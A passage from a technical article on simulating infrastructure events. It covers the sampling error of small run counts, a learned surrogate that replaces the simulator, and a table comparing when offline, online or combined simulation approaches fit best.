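An operator could start the same simulations from the live state of a network, but 25 runs are too few to distinguish responses with similar failure rates. If a response fails 10% of the time, an estimate from 25 runs is typically off by 6 percentage points. Engineers can use saved states to compare the responses offline with thousands of runs, then simulate only the few remaining candidates live.

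López and Azarbahram also replaced the simulator with a learned surrogate, and the estimated failure probabilities stayed close to those from the simulator. Training the surrogate took 20,000 simulated runs, or about 24 million time steps at the standard length. That is nearly five times the simulation allotted to one estimate, so the surrogate is worth training only if operators will use it repeatedly or need answers faster than the simulator can provide them.

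### Conditions that favour each approach

| | Offline | Online | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to act** | Less than one simulation takes | Much longer than all the stages together | Operators need a first answer at once but can improve it later |
| **Variety of events** | A few parameters matter, or people can list the cases | Conditions differ from every stored case | Familiar events occur in changing conditions |
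| **Measurements** | Too sparse or too late to describe the event | Good enough to settle most unknown parameters | Good for the state beforehand, or improving during the event |
| **Computers** | Events are too rare to justify machines on standby | Regular forecasts keep the machines busy | Advance work reduces the number of live runs |
| **Example** | Emergency response to a grid fault | An approaching storm | A lorry breakdown on a busy motorway |
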